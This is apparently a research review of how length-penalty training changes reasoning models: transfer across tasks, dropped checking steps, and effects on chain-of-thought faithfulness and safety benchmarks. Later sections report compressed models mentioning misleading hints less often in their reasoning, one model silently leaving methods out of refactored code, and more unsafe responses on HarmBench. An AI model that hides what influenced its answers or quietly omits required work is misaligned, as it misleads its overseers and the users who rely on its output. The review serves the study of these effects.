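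Even the control was trained towards shorter answers, because it had a limit of 8,192 tokens. That limit alone, applied during mathematics training, cut the length of code by 41%.

Training without an explicit length penalty can also account for most of a shortened model's gain in coding accuracy. *Anti-Length Shift* compares several versions of DeepSeek's distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model on LiveCodeBench. The original scored 16.4% with 13,706 tokens. DeepScaleR-Preview, a published model trained from it by reinforcement learning on mathematics, scored 21.0% with 10,076. The version trained with the paper's own method scored 22.6% with 6,903. DeepScaleR-Preview therefore achieved about three-quarters of the total accuracy gain, but only about half of the reduction in tokens.

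The results were similar on HumanEval, an older set of short programming exercises. DeepScaleR-Preview raised accuracy from 64.7% to 69.6% but wrote slightly more than the original model. The model trained with the new method scored 70.7% and wrote 35% less than the original. The two models were trained differently, so this comparison is rougher than the one in the RoRecomp study.

### Where length or accuracy did not carry over

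The clearest examples of weak transfer come from the method in *Correct, Concise and Complete*, which penalizes only the text after the first correct answer. It shortened Qwen3-8B's responses by 36% on MATH500 and 30% on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge. The saving was only 11% on LiveCodeBench and 12% on LongBench v2, whose multiple-choice questions are about documents of 8,000 to 2 million words.

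A second version of the method also trains the model to drop the summary before its final answer. It saved 50% on MATH500 but just 8% on code and 14% on long documents. Accuracy fell by 1.8 points on code and 2.1 on long documents.

The Amazon team attributes the small savings to training mainly on mathematics. That can't be the whole explanation, because models trained on mathematics with other penalties in the same comparison had much larger savings. Kimi's formula shortened code by 39% and responses about long documents by 56%, but it also lowered accuracy by 3.7 points on code and 2.6 on long documents.

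The difference probably comes from what each penalty discourages. Kimi's formula favors shorter answers regardless of what they leave out, while the Amazon method discourages only the text that follows a correct answer. In mathematics, a model can state its answer and then write pages rechecking it. On a programming problem, it usually writes the finished program at the end, so there may be little text after it to cut.

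Accuracy on these two tests held up better with a cut-off than with Kimi's formula. Training with every response limited to 8,000 tokens shortened code by 15% with no change in accuracy, and responses about long documents by 22% with a gain of 0.2 points. But accuracy fell by 6.6 points on AIME 2025, a test in the training domain, mathematics.

Bian and colleagues tested released models from three rival methods, Laser, AdaptThink and JET. Compared with the original model, the 1.5-billion-parameter versions wrote 42%, 57% and 29% less on mathematics, but 3%, 2% and 10% more on the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench.

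However, *Anti-Length Shift* reports that AdaptThink's model wrote 19% less on LiveCodeBench, and that one version of Laser wrote 55% less. The original model averaged 13,706 tokens in those tests but only 6,218 in Bian and colleagues' tests. A lower token limit in Bian and colleagues' tests could explain the difference. It would cut off the original model's longest programs, which would lower its average and hide any saving, so the failures are less certain.

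The same doubt applies to a fourth rival, LC-R1, which rewards a model for removing unnecessary checks. In Bian and colleagues' tests, its 1.5-billion-parameter model wrote 48% less code but solved 9.5% of the problems instead of 12.8%. The 7-billion-parameter model fell from 19.2% to 16.1%. *Anti-Length Shift* reports losses of 1.3 and 0.4 points for the two sizes. Accuracy fell in both sets of tests, but the results conflict on whether the drop is large enough to matter.

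Shortening a model's answers too much on mathematics can also lower its accuracy on tasks it never trained on. In the RoRecomp experiments, cutting the share of rollouts used in the main updates from 80% to 50% pushed the 1.5-billion-parameter model towards much shorter answers. Its accuracy on mathematics fell from 48.2% to 40.1%. Accuracy also fell on two benchmarks it had never trained on, from 39.9% to 35.1% on GPQA and from 20.5% to 15.5% on LiveCodeBench.

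### A general habit of writing less

The simplest explanation for transfer is that the model uses the same weights for every task, so an update from a mathematics problem also changes how likely it is to stop, recheck or start a new approach on other tasks.

*Anti-Length Shift* offers some evidence for this from the opposite case, where training lengthens answers. The researchers tracked problems that a model already solved in every rollout when ordinary reinforcement learning began. These problems provided no training signal, but the model's responses to them still grew longer during training, as did its responses to similar held-out test problems.

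Words such as "however" and "wait" also became more frequent on both easy and hard problems. The researchers conclude that learning to explore on hard problems made the model explore everywhere. This shows the habit spreading between difficulty levels within mathematics, which doesn't prove that it spreads between subjects, though the mechanism would be the same.

Their remedy is to truncate the longest outliers. When every rollout in a group is correct, the software cuts any response more than three standard deviations longer than the average, provided this removes at least 32 tokens. It then rescores the truncated response, giving it zero if the answer was cut off. This affected fewer than 0.5% of responses.

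The paper argues that such a small intervention is enough to correct the whole tendency, but its experiment without the truncation suggests a more modest effect. On AIME 2024, answers fell from 15,498 tokens to 5,151 with the truncation and to 6,879 without it. More than four fifths of the saving therefore came from the rest of the training, which included an 8,000-token limit.

The agent results fit this explanation better than most, because the number of rounds fell in both experiments even though neither penalized it. Aggarwal and Welleck's L1 models, which learned on mathematics to keep to a requested length, provide another kind of support. Their accuracy also rose with the number of tokens allowed on GPQA, LSAT questions and MMLU, though less steadily on MMLU. A model can evidently carry over a rule for adjusting length as well as a general tendency toward short answers.

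But Fan and colleagues' model wrote more on code and science after Hint Tuning, which suggests that it hadn't learned a completely general habit of writing briefly. What a model learns from short examples may depend on whether they show it when to stop or only how to solve that type of problem briefly.

### Losing a shared checking routine

A narrower possibility is that training weakens the model's routine of doubting and rechecking its answers, which it uses in many subjects. Bian and colleagues counted words that signal hesitation or a change of direction in their trained model's mathematics responses. "But" became 79% less frequent and "Wait" 86% less frequent, both larger drops than the 63% fall in the number of reasoning steps.

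Deng and colleagues also found that checking and exploration became less frequent per hundred words after ConPress, while planning stayed about the same. In the LEASH study, however, phrases such as "recheck" and "re-evaluate" fell from 9.4 per response to 3.7 as responses shrank from 16,900 tokens to 6,200, so the shorter responses contained about as much checking per token as before.

The Amazon penalty mainly discourages checks after the answer, so comparing its savings with those from Kimi's formula gives a rough idea of how much of the transfer a drop in such checking could explain. The Amazon penalty saved 56% as much as Kimi's formula on MATH500 and 58% as much on CommonsenseQA, but only 40% on GPQA, 29% on LiveCodeBench and 21% on long documents. Less checking might therefore explain a good part of the transfer to short factual questions, but much less of the transfer to code.

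This comparison is indirect because the two methods also differ in strength and in how they prepare the model for reinforcement learning. A direct test would count checks in code and science responses before and after training. All the word counts above come from mathematics, so they can't show whether the same routine disappeared in other tasks.

If training for shorter answers makes a model check its work less, the model should lose little accuracy on questions it would have answered correctly without checking, and more on programming tasks where a check would have caught a missing edge case. LC-R1's lower scores on code would fit that pattern.

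### Why accuracy often survives

Neither explanation accounts for why accuracy on other tasks usually changes so little. One likely reason is that reinforcement learning is on-policy, meaning the model trains on responses it has just written. An update shifts probability among responses the model already gives. Fine-tuning on someone else's solutions trains the model to write text it would rarely have produced, which may disturb more of its existing behavior.

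In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-14B on mathematics with different methods. Models trained by reinforcement learning generally kept their abilities on other tasks, while fine-tuned models often lost some. Fine-tuning also changed the models' internal representations and word choice more. These results support the idea that on-policy training does little damage to other abilities, but the models were trained for correctness, so the study doesn't show that this holds under a length penalty.

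One run in the Amazon comparison comes close to testing this. With a limit of 16,000 tokens, which the team treats as equivalent to no length penalty, Qwen3-8B's accuracy changed by +0.4 points on GPQA, −0.6 on LiveCodeBench and −0.4 on LongBench v2. Kimi's penalty, also applied on-policy and in the same domain, changed those scores by −1.7, −3.7 and −2.6. On-policy training therefore did little harm by itself, but it didn't prevent accuracy from falling under a strong penalty.

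Fine-tuning isn't always harmful either. ConPress trains a model on its own solutions, and the losses on MMLU were about a point or less. By contrast, *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* reports failed attempts to fine-tune on solutions from which software had deleted low-confidence passages. The deletions removed useful self-corrections and left later steps referring to missing text. It may matter less whether the training method is reinforcement learning than whether the short text is coherent and close to what the model would write.

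### How much rests on small Qwen models

Most of this evidence comes from closely related models. Every row of the six-method table except MiMo's starts from a Qwen model, counting DeepSeek's distilled models, which are Qwen models fine-tuned on R1's output. None of the starting models has more than 8 billion parameters. The training data also overlap, since the Amazon method, ExpThink, RoRecomp, dynamic outlier truncation and the token-value study all draw their problems from the DeepScaleR collection. Five positive results are therefore weaker support than five independent replications would be.

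The distilled models may also be unusually easy to shorten across subjects. They learned their long style of reasoning by imitating R1 and use it for every kind of question, so shortening it in mathematics could shorten it everywhere. A model that learned to reason separately in each subject through its own reinforcement learning might behave differently.

Xiaomi's experiments are the main exception, since MiMo comes from another family and MiMo-V2-Flash is far larger. But the larger model trained on mathematics, code and logic in one experiment and on agent work in the other. The Amazon team trained Qwen3-32B on mathematics alone. Across seven benchmarks, three of them in mathematics, its responses became 41% shorter and its scores fell by 2.7 points on average. These averages don't show how much of either change occurred on code or long documents.

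## Telling economical reasoning from mere shortness

A model that writes 40% fewer tokens and scores about the same may have stopped repeating itself, or it may have stopped doing work that the benchmark rarely needs. Telling these cases apart requires checking what the model cut from its responses, because both can produce the same length and accuracy.

A model can shorten a response in three ways. It can write the same steps in fewer words, drop steps that add nothing, or drop steps that the answer depends on. It can do all three in the same response.

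### One problem, answered four ways

Suppose pens cost €2 for a pack of three, orders over €10 get 10% off, and a customer wants 18 pens. The table shows a full answer and three shorter ones.

| Response | Text |
|---|---|
| Full answer | I need 18 ÷ 3 = 6 packs. Each pack costs €2, so that comes to 6 × 2 = €12. The discount is for orders over €10, and €12 is over €10, so it applies. 10% of €12 is €1.20, which leaves €10.80. Let me check the €12 another way: one pen costs €2/3, and 18 × 2/3 = 12. So the answer is €10.80. |
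| Same steps, fewer words | 18/3 = 6 packs. 6 × 2 = 12. 12 > 10, so 10% off. 12 − 1.2 = 10.8. Check: 18 × 2/3 = 12. €10.80. |
| Fewer redundant steps | I need 18 ÷ 3 = 6 packs. Each pack costs €2, so that comes to 6 × 2 = €12. The discount is for orders over €10, and €12 is over €10, so it applies. 10% of €12 is €1.20, which leaves €10.80. |
| Fewer necessary steps | I need 18 ÷ 3 = 6 packs. Each pack costs €2, so that comes to 6 × 2 = €12. 10% of €12 is €1.20, which leaves €10.80. |

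All four answers are correct, but the last one leaves out the check that the order qualifies for the discount. It is right only because €12 is over €10. For 12 pens, the same method gives €7.20, when the correct price is €8.

So it makes more sense to call a step necessary for a kind of problem than for a single answer. A step is necessary if leaving it out lowers accuracy across problems of that kind. By this definition, calculating the €12 a second time is redundant for a model that never gets such sums wrong, but necessary for one that often does.

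Rechecking can raise the score only if it changes the answer. In Chang and colleagues' MATH500 test, the final answer differed from the first in 4.2% of responses, so rechecking could change the score by at most 4.2 percentage points.

*How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) builds the distinction into a mathematical model. At each point, the reasoning either advances the solution, idles or stops, and the answer is correct if the reasoning has made at least *K* advancing steps by the time it stops. If the reward depends only on correctness, idling carries no penalty and stopping too soon forfeits the reward, so the language model has no incentive to stop. This is a neat account of why redundancy arises, but the mathematical model classes verification, reformulation and self-reflection as idling by definition, so it can't represent a check that finds a mistake or help decide which checks to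 keep.

The following measurements would help to separate the three kinds of shortening.

| Measurement | Same steps, fewer words | Fewer redundant steps | Fewer necessary steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per step | Falls | About the same | About the same |
| Steps per answer | Same | Falls | Falls |
| Accuracy on problems where the dropped step matters | Same | Same | Falls |
| Accuracy when the prompt asks for full working | Same | Same | Recovers |

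Real results will be less clear-cut. Terse wording can itself make answers worse, because the model computes as it writes and fewer tokens give it less computation. The last row also assumes that the model can still carry out the missing step when prompted to.

### The same search in shorter notation

Li and colleagues at Xiaomi trained Qwen3-30B-A3B for accuracy, then for compression, then for accuracy again. During compression, full sentences gave way to a "telegraphic" style, with fragments such as "cosine even, sine odd" and formulas running into scraps of prose. When training for accuracy resumed, the style largely reverted to ordinary language. The same thing happened in the second round.

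The shortest responses in the test set stayed short after the model went back to writing full sentences. This suggests that the model shortened its answers to easy problems by dropping steps, since savings from telegraphic wording alone should have disappeared. The evidence is thin, though, because the researchers tracked the minimum length at each checkpoint, which can depend on a single response, and judged the style by reading examples rather than measuring it.

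Arora and Zanette show terse notation in more detail in a side experiment on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a base model with no habit of long reasoning, with and without their length penalty (α = 0.1). Both versions learned to try one combination after another. The version without the penalty introduced each attempt with "Try", joined the calculations with "then" and ended with "but this doesn't work". The version with the penalty wrote only the calculations and "Nope".

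In the printed example, the terse model rejected two combinations of 32, 45, 76 and 54, then found the solution, 76 + 54 − 45 − 32 = 53. The wordy model had an easier puzzle, making 95 from 71, 3 and 72, but failed after more than thirty attempts, including several repeated combinations. It computed the solution, 71 + 72/3 = 95, as part of a longer expression but kept searching. Its final answer used 72 twice and came to 119.

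Two examples from different puzzles aren't enough to tell how much of the saving came from wording, but the saving was large on average. At 59% training accuracy, the model trained without the penalty averaged 432 tokens and the one trained with it averaged 139. But the penalty also lowered accuracy on validation puzzles. The model trained with it peaked at 59.7% after about 400 steps, while the other reached 67.5% after about 220, so some of the longer answers' extra searching was evidently useful.

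### Counting checks and second thoughts

Counting the steps in an answer is a direct way to look for missing ones. Arora and Zanette counted three kinds in answers to MATH500, comparing the original model with the one trained at α = 0.4, their heaviest penalty. Verifications fell from 4.6 per answer to 1.2. Backtracking, where the model abandons a line of reasoning and returns to an earlier point, fell from 19.1 to 6.4, and exploration of alternative approaches fell from 6.3 to 2.1.

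A shorter answer contains less of everything, so these figures don't establish that the model has nearly stopped checking its work. A model that checks itself once every thousand tokens will do so four times in a 4,000-token answer and twice in a 2,000-token one.

Correcting for length can reverse the conclusion. On MATH500 at α = 0.4, answers from the 7-billion-parameter model became 59% shorter and those from the 1.5-billion-parameter model 74% shorter. The table divides the same counts by each model's average lengths.

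| Per 1,000 tokens | With the 7B model's lengths | With the 1.5B model's lengths |
|---|---|---|
| Verifications | 1.1 → 0.7 | 0.9 → 0.9 |
| Backtracks | 4.7 → 3.8 | 3.6 → 4.6 |
| Explorations | 1.5 → 1.3 | 1.2 → 1.5 |

All three rates fall with the smaller cut in length, but with the larger cut, the same counts would mean that the model verified at the same rate as before and backtracked at a higher rate.

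Rates can also mislead, because a model that cuts filler and keeps every check will make more checks per thousand tokens without checking any more than before. Terse wording also interferes with counts of particular words. Li and colleagues found that "but" became rarer during compression both in total and as a share of all tokens, so shorter answers don't fully explain the drop. Both figures rose again in the next round of accuracy training. During compression, the model may have been reconsidering less, or it may have dropped conjunctions along with the rest of its grammar. In the Countdown example, "Nope" serves the same purpose as "but this doesn't work" when an attempt fails, and a search for "but" would miss it.

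Two researchers ran into several of these difficulties in early 2026, when they trained Qwen3-4B with Arora and Zanette's reward on about 2,400 mathematics problems. On the training problems, the model wrote "wait" less often per token as training went on. The longest correct rollout for a problem tended to have a higher rate of "wait" than the shortest, so favouring short rollouts would lower the rate.

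The pattern was different on multiple-choice questions that included a hint. Among responses that switched to the hinted answer, the model trained at α = 0.4 wrote "wait" about as often per token as the one trained without a penalty. When only short responses were compared, it wrote "wait" more often. The researchers suspected Simpson's paradox, in which an overall trend disappears or reverses within groups. They reached no firm conclusion about what happened to backtracking.

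Averages can also hide a change in how a model reasons. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) tested a small model on 80 physics problems, with 100 attempts at each, before and after reinforcement learning. The average response barely changed, going from 7,148 tokens to 7,136 and from 24.2 instances of backtracking to 23.9. But the trained model backtracked more in its correct attempts and less in its incorrect ones, where the average fell from 31.4 to 27.7. The training had no length penalty, so the result doesn't show what a penalty does. It does show why a developer should count steps separately in right and wrong answers. Wrong answers contain far more backtracking, so a change in accuracy alone will shift the overall average.

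Even a perfect count would not distinguish a useful check from a useless one. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* follows the word "Wait" through a single response. The "Wait" at token 54 introduced a check that caught a misreading of the question, and the one at token 103 introduced a mild correction. The one at token 575 marked confusion, and the one at token 1,273 reopened a step the model had already confirmed, which added about 700 tokens.

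The paper also reports the probability the model assigned to each of these words. Compared with the average for the response, the two useful words were slightly more probable, and the two wasteful ones were about four standard deviations less probable. Probability might therefore distinguish them with little computation, but four words from one response are very weak evidence. A word can also have a low probability because the model is uncertain, which is when a check should be most useful.

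Less backtracking does not always mean worse reasoning, either. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (2025) trained some models to solve Countdown and Sudoku problems by searching with backtracking, and others to give solutions directly. Whether backtracking beat sampling several direct solutions depended on the task, including how deep the search had to go, and on the model's size and training. A fall from 19 backtracks to 6 could therefore be an improvement on one kind of problem and a loss on another.

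The step scores that Li and colleagues use in SWAP and the penalty on later text in *Correct, Concise and Complete* can also undervalue a step that helps only on other problems, such as the discount check in the pen example.

### Cutting answers that had little to spare

The clearest case of a length penalty cutting needed reasoning comes from a model that already gave short answers. *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on short solutions to word problems, then trained it for 50 steps with a length penalty. The reward was 1 for a correct answer minus 0.005 for every token. The table gives accuracy and average length on four sets of arithmetic problems.

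| | Before | Step 30 | Step 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 53.9%; 78.4 tokens | 41.6%; 48.2 | 35.6%; 29.4 |
| GSM-Hard | 15.3%; 97.3 | 12.2%; 59.7 | 8.1%; 39.5 |
| MultiArith | 97.8%; 41.3 | 92.2%; 27.7 | 83.9%; 17.7 |
| SVAMP | 64.3%; 40.1 | 60.7%; 25.7 | 54.3%; 16.6 |

A 78-token solution to a school problem is mostly calculation, so there was little repetition to remove. On GSM8K the model lost a third of its correct answers.

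Training nevertheless raised the average reward on GSM8K, from about 0.15 (0.539 − 0.005 × 78.4) to about 0.21 at step 50 (0.356 − 0.005 × 29.4). Saving 49 tokens added 0.245 to the reward, more than the 0.183 lost in accuracy. Here the developer can see from the formula that the penalty rewards the model for leaving work out.

This penalty per token is a hundred times the 0.05 per thousand tokens used in the earlier examples, so a milder one would probably have done less damage. The paper uses the result to argue for moving reasoning into hidden numerical steps, so there was little reason to look for the best setting. The table also has no control run without the penalty. Still, the result shows why the starting length matters when judging a percentage cut, since a 60% cut from 4,000 tokens leaves room for a full solution, while the same cut from 78 tokens leaves about 20 words.

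### Skipped words and missing methods

Even when a reasoning model has plenty of repetition to cut, it can also leave out work, and a mathematics benchmark may not show this. The two researchers who trained Qwen3-4B saw no decline on AIME 2025 during training, though they sampled only one response per problem at each checkpoint. They then looked in detail at two tasks unlike its training tasks.

The first was proofreading. They gave the model a text of about 2,500 tokens with one misspelling, "independant", and asked it to count the spelling errors. The original model went through the text word by word and gave the right count in 94% of 100 attempts. After 100 training steps at α = 0.4, it was right in 84%. In half of the wrong attempts, it went through the text a paragraph at a time and reported no errors.

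The researchers put the difference at about 2.3 standard deviations, so chance is an unlikely explanation but not a negligible one. The breakdown of errors makes the result more convincing, because about eight of the 16 wrong attempts came from checking by paragraph, and the remaining eight are close to the original model's total of six. The change of method therefore accounts for nearly the whole drop.

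The model chose the quicker method at the start of its chain of thought, before it had written anything it could cut short. The researchers conclude that the penalty affects high-level decisions as well as local wording, and that the model seems to predict how many tokens a method will take. When they told it to work step by step, it went back to checking each word, so it had kept that ability but become less likely to use it.

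All 100 attempts used the same text with the same error, so they measure how reliably the model handles that text, not how well it proofreads in general. The comparison was with the model before any reinforcement learning, so without a result for the control model trained at α = 0, nobody can tell how much of the change came from the penalty.

In the second task, taken from a set of code-refactoring problems, the model receives the code of a class, a unit of a program that contains several functions called methods. It must turn one method into a standalone function, update any code that calls it, and return the complete program. The researchers ran three models 50 times on each problem: the original, one trained for 100 steps without a penalty, and their most compressed model, trained for 100 steps at α = 0.4 and then 60 at α = 0.6.

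On two of the problems, the compressed model did much worse. It wrote the new function correctly and copied the class up to the place where the old method had been. Then it often stopped, leaving out every method that came later. None of those methods called the function that had moved, so they needed copying but no changes.

The researchers then reordered the methods so that one of the later ones did need an edit, and performance recovered fully. The model could evidently produce the rest of the class, and did so when it still had an edit to make.

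They interpret this as a mild and selective form of laziness, because the model made all the important changes and skipped only verbatim copying. I think that describes the reasoning fairly but is too generous about the result. The task required the full working code. A programmer who pasted the output over the original file would lose every method after the cut, and a coding tool that replaced the file automatically would delete them without anyone looking. If the user had wanted to see only the changes, the same omission would have been a welcome saving. Whether the copying was necessary depends on how the output is used, which the model can't learn from its training on mathematics.

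The researchers picked these cases to study in depth, so they don't show how common such omissions are. There was little sign of them in ordinary conversation. On 100 requests from real users, a judge model found about as much missing or excessive information in answers from the model trained at α = 0.4 as in the control's.

### Whether the savings are cosmetic

Li and colleagues conclude that compression is "not cosmetic brevity, but an inherent computation policy", meaning that the model learns what to keep and what to forget. Their telegraphic examples count against the claim that the brevity isn't cosmetic, since the model saved at least some tokens through wording alone. Most of the reduction in length also disappeared in the same training rounds that ordinary language returned. But words such as "but" came back too, so the later training may have restored reasoning steps as well as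 grammar.

Other evidence supports them. Their compressed software agent took about half as many rounds per task as before. Each round includes a command that the computer runs, so a change in prose style can't explain the drop.

Savings also tend to be larger on easier problems, which suggests that the models learned more than terse writing, since terseness alone should shrink answers by about the same percentage everywhere. Xiaomi's model saved more on MATH500 than on the harder AIME 2025. The gap is much wider for Arora and Zanette's 7-billion-parameter model at α = 0.2, which kept 73% of its tokens on AIME 2024 and only 17% on the easier GSM8K.

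A rough calculation shows how much of that saving could come from terser wording. Suppose terser wording explains the whole cut on AIME, and the model became equally terse on GSM8K. That would shorten GSM8K answers to 73% of their original length. To get from 73% to 17%, the model must have dropped about three quarters of the remaining content. This assumes that prose and formulas compress equally well and that AIME answers gained no new steps. Neither assumption seems likely to be wrong by enough to explain the difference.

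The savings are therefore more than cosmetic, but that doesn't make them economical. A model that checks a text by paragraph, or leaves half a class out of a program, is also computing the answer differently. On GSM8K, where most of the content was removed, accuracy fell by 4.8 points. Li and colleagues saw the extreme case after too much compression, when a model lost nearly everything it needed to keep and gave wrong answers immediately.

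There is good evidence that length penalties change what the model computes, but this does not show that the model has learned which work it can safely omit. The proofreading result suggests that it learned from mathematics problems what to omit, then applied this to a task where the answer may depend on a single word.

### Four checks to run on a shortened model

A developer can test for missing work without reading thousands of responses. Each test should compare the original model, the model trained with the length penalty and, if possible, a control given the same training without the penalty.

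1. Break down the savings by difficulty. Sort test problems by how often the original model solves them, using one set of responses for the sorting and a fresh set for the comparison. In each group, record the percentage saved and the change in accuracy. Similar savings in every group suggest terser wording. Large savings on easy problems with steady accuracy suggest that the model dropped repetition. If accuracy falls in any group, including the easiest, the model has probably lost steps it needed there.

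2. Reorder or alter tasks so that a skippable step starts to matter. In a refactoring problem, move a method that needs editing to the end of the file. In a word problem, change the numbers so that a condition no longer holds, as with 12 pens instead of 18. A model that had sound reasons for skipping the step will adjust, while one that skips it out of habit will fail on the new version. For code, also test a version in which nothing after the first edit needs changing, and check that the output still contains the whole file.

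3. Include tasks that need exhaustive checking. Proofreading, counting entries in a long list, and comparing two versions of a contract all require the model to look at every item, and a program can score them automatically. Vary the text, the number of errors and their position, because a model that always reports no errors will look perfect on clean texts. With 100 attempts per model, a drop from 94% to 84% is about 2.3 standard errors. With 300, it would be about 4.

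4. Ask for full working. Run the tasks again with an instruction to go through every item or show every step, and give the original model the same instruction, since it may benefit too. If the shortened model's answers get longer and its accuracy recovers, training had taught it to skip necessary work that it can still do. The developer can then add the instruction for those tasks or train with a lighter penalty. If the answers get longer and accuracy stays the same, the missing text was probably redundant for those tasks. If accuracy stays low even with full working, a prompt won't fix the problem, and an earlier checkpoint is a better choice.

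## Effects on stated reasons, refusals and factual caution

A length penalty can change how a model behaves without changing its score on a mathematics test. In most of the methods described so far, the reward depends only on the final answer and the number of tokens. But training updates the same weights that govern whether the model explains how it reached an answer, refuses to help with fraud, or identifies questions that have no answer.

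The training problems also don't reward the model for keeping these behaviors. Arora and Zanette removed proof questions and kept only problems with a numerical answer that a program could read. A model trained on such problems never earns a reward for replying that a question can't be answered. The problems contain no harmful requests or misleading suggestions.

### Planting a reason and looking for it

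Faithfulness is the degree to which a model's written reasoning states what led to its answer. It matters most to developers who scan chains of thought for signs of cheating or deception. Researchers can't look up a model's real reasons, so they supply one and check whether it appears in the written reasoning.

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question.
2. It answers the same question with a hint added, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C.
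3. The researchers keep only the cases where the model switched from another answer to C.
4. They check whether the chain of thought discloses the hint.

Arora and Zanette searched the reasoning for words such as "Stanford" and "professor". The faithfulness rate is the share of switched answers whose reasoning contains such words. It fell from 0.622 for the original model to between 0.480 and 0.583 after training.

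However researchers score the test, it counts some accurate explanations as unfaithful. Models sample their answers, so some switches happen by chance, and an accurate explanation of those switches would not credit the hint. If training makes a model's answers more consistent, fewer switches happen by chance, and the faithfulness rate can rise without the model disclosing any more than before.

### Mentioning a hint or relying on it

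The two researchers who trained Qwen3-4B with Arora and Zanette's reward reran the hint test on the released checkpoints and got the opposite result. They had a language model judge each response, and counted a response as faithful only if it said the answer depended on the hint. For every style of hint they tried, faithfulness rose with the strength of the penalty. It also rose in their own training runs with Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B. Models whose reasoning had shrunk more on MATH500 had higher faithfulness rates on the hint test.

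When they counted mentions instead, their results agreed with Arora and Zanette's within the margin of error for all but one checkpoint. So the earlier finding holds, and most of the disagreement comes from what each study counts. Suppose a model writes that the professor favors C but that it should work the problem out for itself, then chooses C. A word search counts this response as faithful, but the judge does not.

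The invented figures below show how one model can get worse by the first measure and better by the second. Each column describes 100 switched answers.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Says the answer depends on the hint | 20 | 35 |
| Mentions the hint but doesn't rely on it | 42 | 17 |
| Never mentions the hint | 38 | 48 |
| **Faithfulness by word search** | **62%** | **52%** |
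| **Faithfulness by the judge's definition** | **20%** | **35%** |

A length penalty could produce this pattern by removing passages in which the model mentions the hint and then dismisses it. There is a good argument for the stricter definition, since a model that writes that it will ignore the professor and then gives the professor's answer has probably given a false account. But someone monitoring the model would also care about the third row, because responses that never mention the hint are the hardest to catch, and in this example there are more of them after training.

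The judge's definition may also favor short responses. Deciding whether reasoning "depends" on a hint takes interpretation, and the dependence is easier to see when the hint and the answer are only a sentence apart.

The rates also differed quite a lot depending on whether the hint came at the start, middle or end of the prompt, and the two researchers had to try several positions before they could reproduce the earlier figures. For their main tests they put it in the middle of the question, where models switched answers most often. Faithfulness rates from different studies therefore can't be compared, even if the studies all used the Stanford professor hint.

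### Responses of the same length

In the original Qwen3-4B, faithfulness varied with response length, so training might have raised it only by making the model write more responses of the lengths that were already most faithful. To test this, the two researchers sorted the switched responses by length and compared models within each length group. The models with heavier penalties still had higher faithfulness rates.

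They then estimated how much of the rise in faithfulness the change in length could explain. In an invented example, the original model is faithful in 60% of short responses and 40% of long ones, and 20% of its responses are short, so its overall rate is 44%. After training, 70% of responses are short, which would raise the overall rate to 54% if the rates for short and long responses stayed the same. If the measured rate is 68%, the change in length explains 10 points of the 24-point rise and leaves 14 points, or 58%, unexplained. For the most heavily penalized Qwen3-4B checkpoint, the unexplained share was about 59%.

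Training therefore did more than make the model choose shorter responses from among those it already gave. The researchers looked for a cause in the model's internal activations and in its backtracking, but found no convincing one. The calculation also doesn't prove that shorter length caused the other 41%, because the groups match responses by length and not by question. The trained model may write briefly about questions that the original discussed at length, and the two models may switch their answers on different questions. Comparing only questions on which both models switched would remove part of this problem.

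The trend may also reverse under a stronger penalty. Faithfulness peaked in roughly the same range of lengths in every version of Qwen3-4B, so a stronger penalty could push responses below that range or, at the extreme, eliminate the chain of thought and the reasons stated in it.

In a second test, the researchers asked the model whether the hint had significantly influenced its choice, with its earlier reasoning still in the prompt. They also asked the question in a negated form, to offset any tendency to answer yes. When the reasoning had mentioned the hint, the penalized model acknowledged the hint's influence more often than the original model did.

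The penalized model also gave that reply more often when it was reading the original model's reasoning. The researchers included this test to control for differences between the texts, but the result weakens the case that the penalized model had become more honest about itself. The penalized model had not produced that answer, so it could not have been reporting an influence on itself. It may just have become more willing to agree that a hint matters.

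The two researchers' most compressed model was more open about hints, but when it left methods out of a program, a judge reading its chain of thought could not detect the decision to omit them.

### Other evidence on informative reasoning

NeuronFeed's *Length penalties in AI reasoning models reduce transparency* summarizes a July 2026 study of Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-14B. Compressed reasoning mentioned misleading hints 7 to 35 percentage points less often, although the hints swayed the final answers almost as much as before. To control for length, the researchers deleted random sentences from full-length reasoning until it was as short as the compressed reasoning, which still mentioned hints far less often. The figures count mentions, so they support Arora and Zanette's result without directly contradicting the rise in stated dependence. The summary gives few details of the training, which limits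 its value as evidence.

Broader measurements are inconclusive. After controlling for accuracy, MacDermott, Wei and colleagues found no consistent effect of length penalties on how much a reader could infer from a model's reasoning. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that longer reasoning is generally more informative to a reader, but that finding concerns reasoning length, not training with a length penalty.

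### Harmful requests and unanswerable questions

*Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared models trained to give shorter answers with their starting models on four benchmarks that do not measure mathematical skill.

- **HarmBench** has 400 harmful requests. A classifier model labels each response safe or unsafe.
- **AgentHarm** has 176 harmful tasks that require several steps and the use of tools. The score is the rate at which the model completes them, so lower is better.
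- **FaithEval** includes questions about a passage that doesn't contain the answer. The model should say so.
- **MMLU-ProX** has knowledge questions in 29 languages.

The models they tested included L1-Exact and L1-Max, which were trained on mathematics with Aggarwal and Welleck's method to keep to a requested length. The table shows the results, in percent, for the largest and smallest of the three starting models.

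| Model | HarmBench, safe | AgentHarm, completed | FaithEval, recognized | MMLU-ProX, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 68.8 | 55.5 | 75.8 | 65.9 |
| L1-Exact | 58.8 | 61.7 | 79.0 | 68.2 |
| L1-Max | 58.0 | 61.3 | 76.2 | 67.2 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 21.5 | not reported | 51.0 | 26.2 |
| L1-Exact | 20.3 | not reported | 34.6 | 25.7 |
| L1-Max | 20.8 | not reported | 36.6 | 28.2 |

With L1-Exact, Qwen3-8B's rate of unsafe responses on HarmBench rose from 31.2% to 41.2%, while its multilingual accuracy rose by about 2 points. The increase in unsafe responses is about three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Labeling errors are also an unlikely explanation, because in an audit of 513 labels, people agreed with the classifier 90% of the time, and its mistakes went in both directions. The rise on AgentHarm is weaker evidence, because the 176 tasks are variants of only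 44 behaviors.

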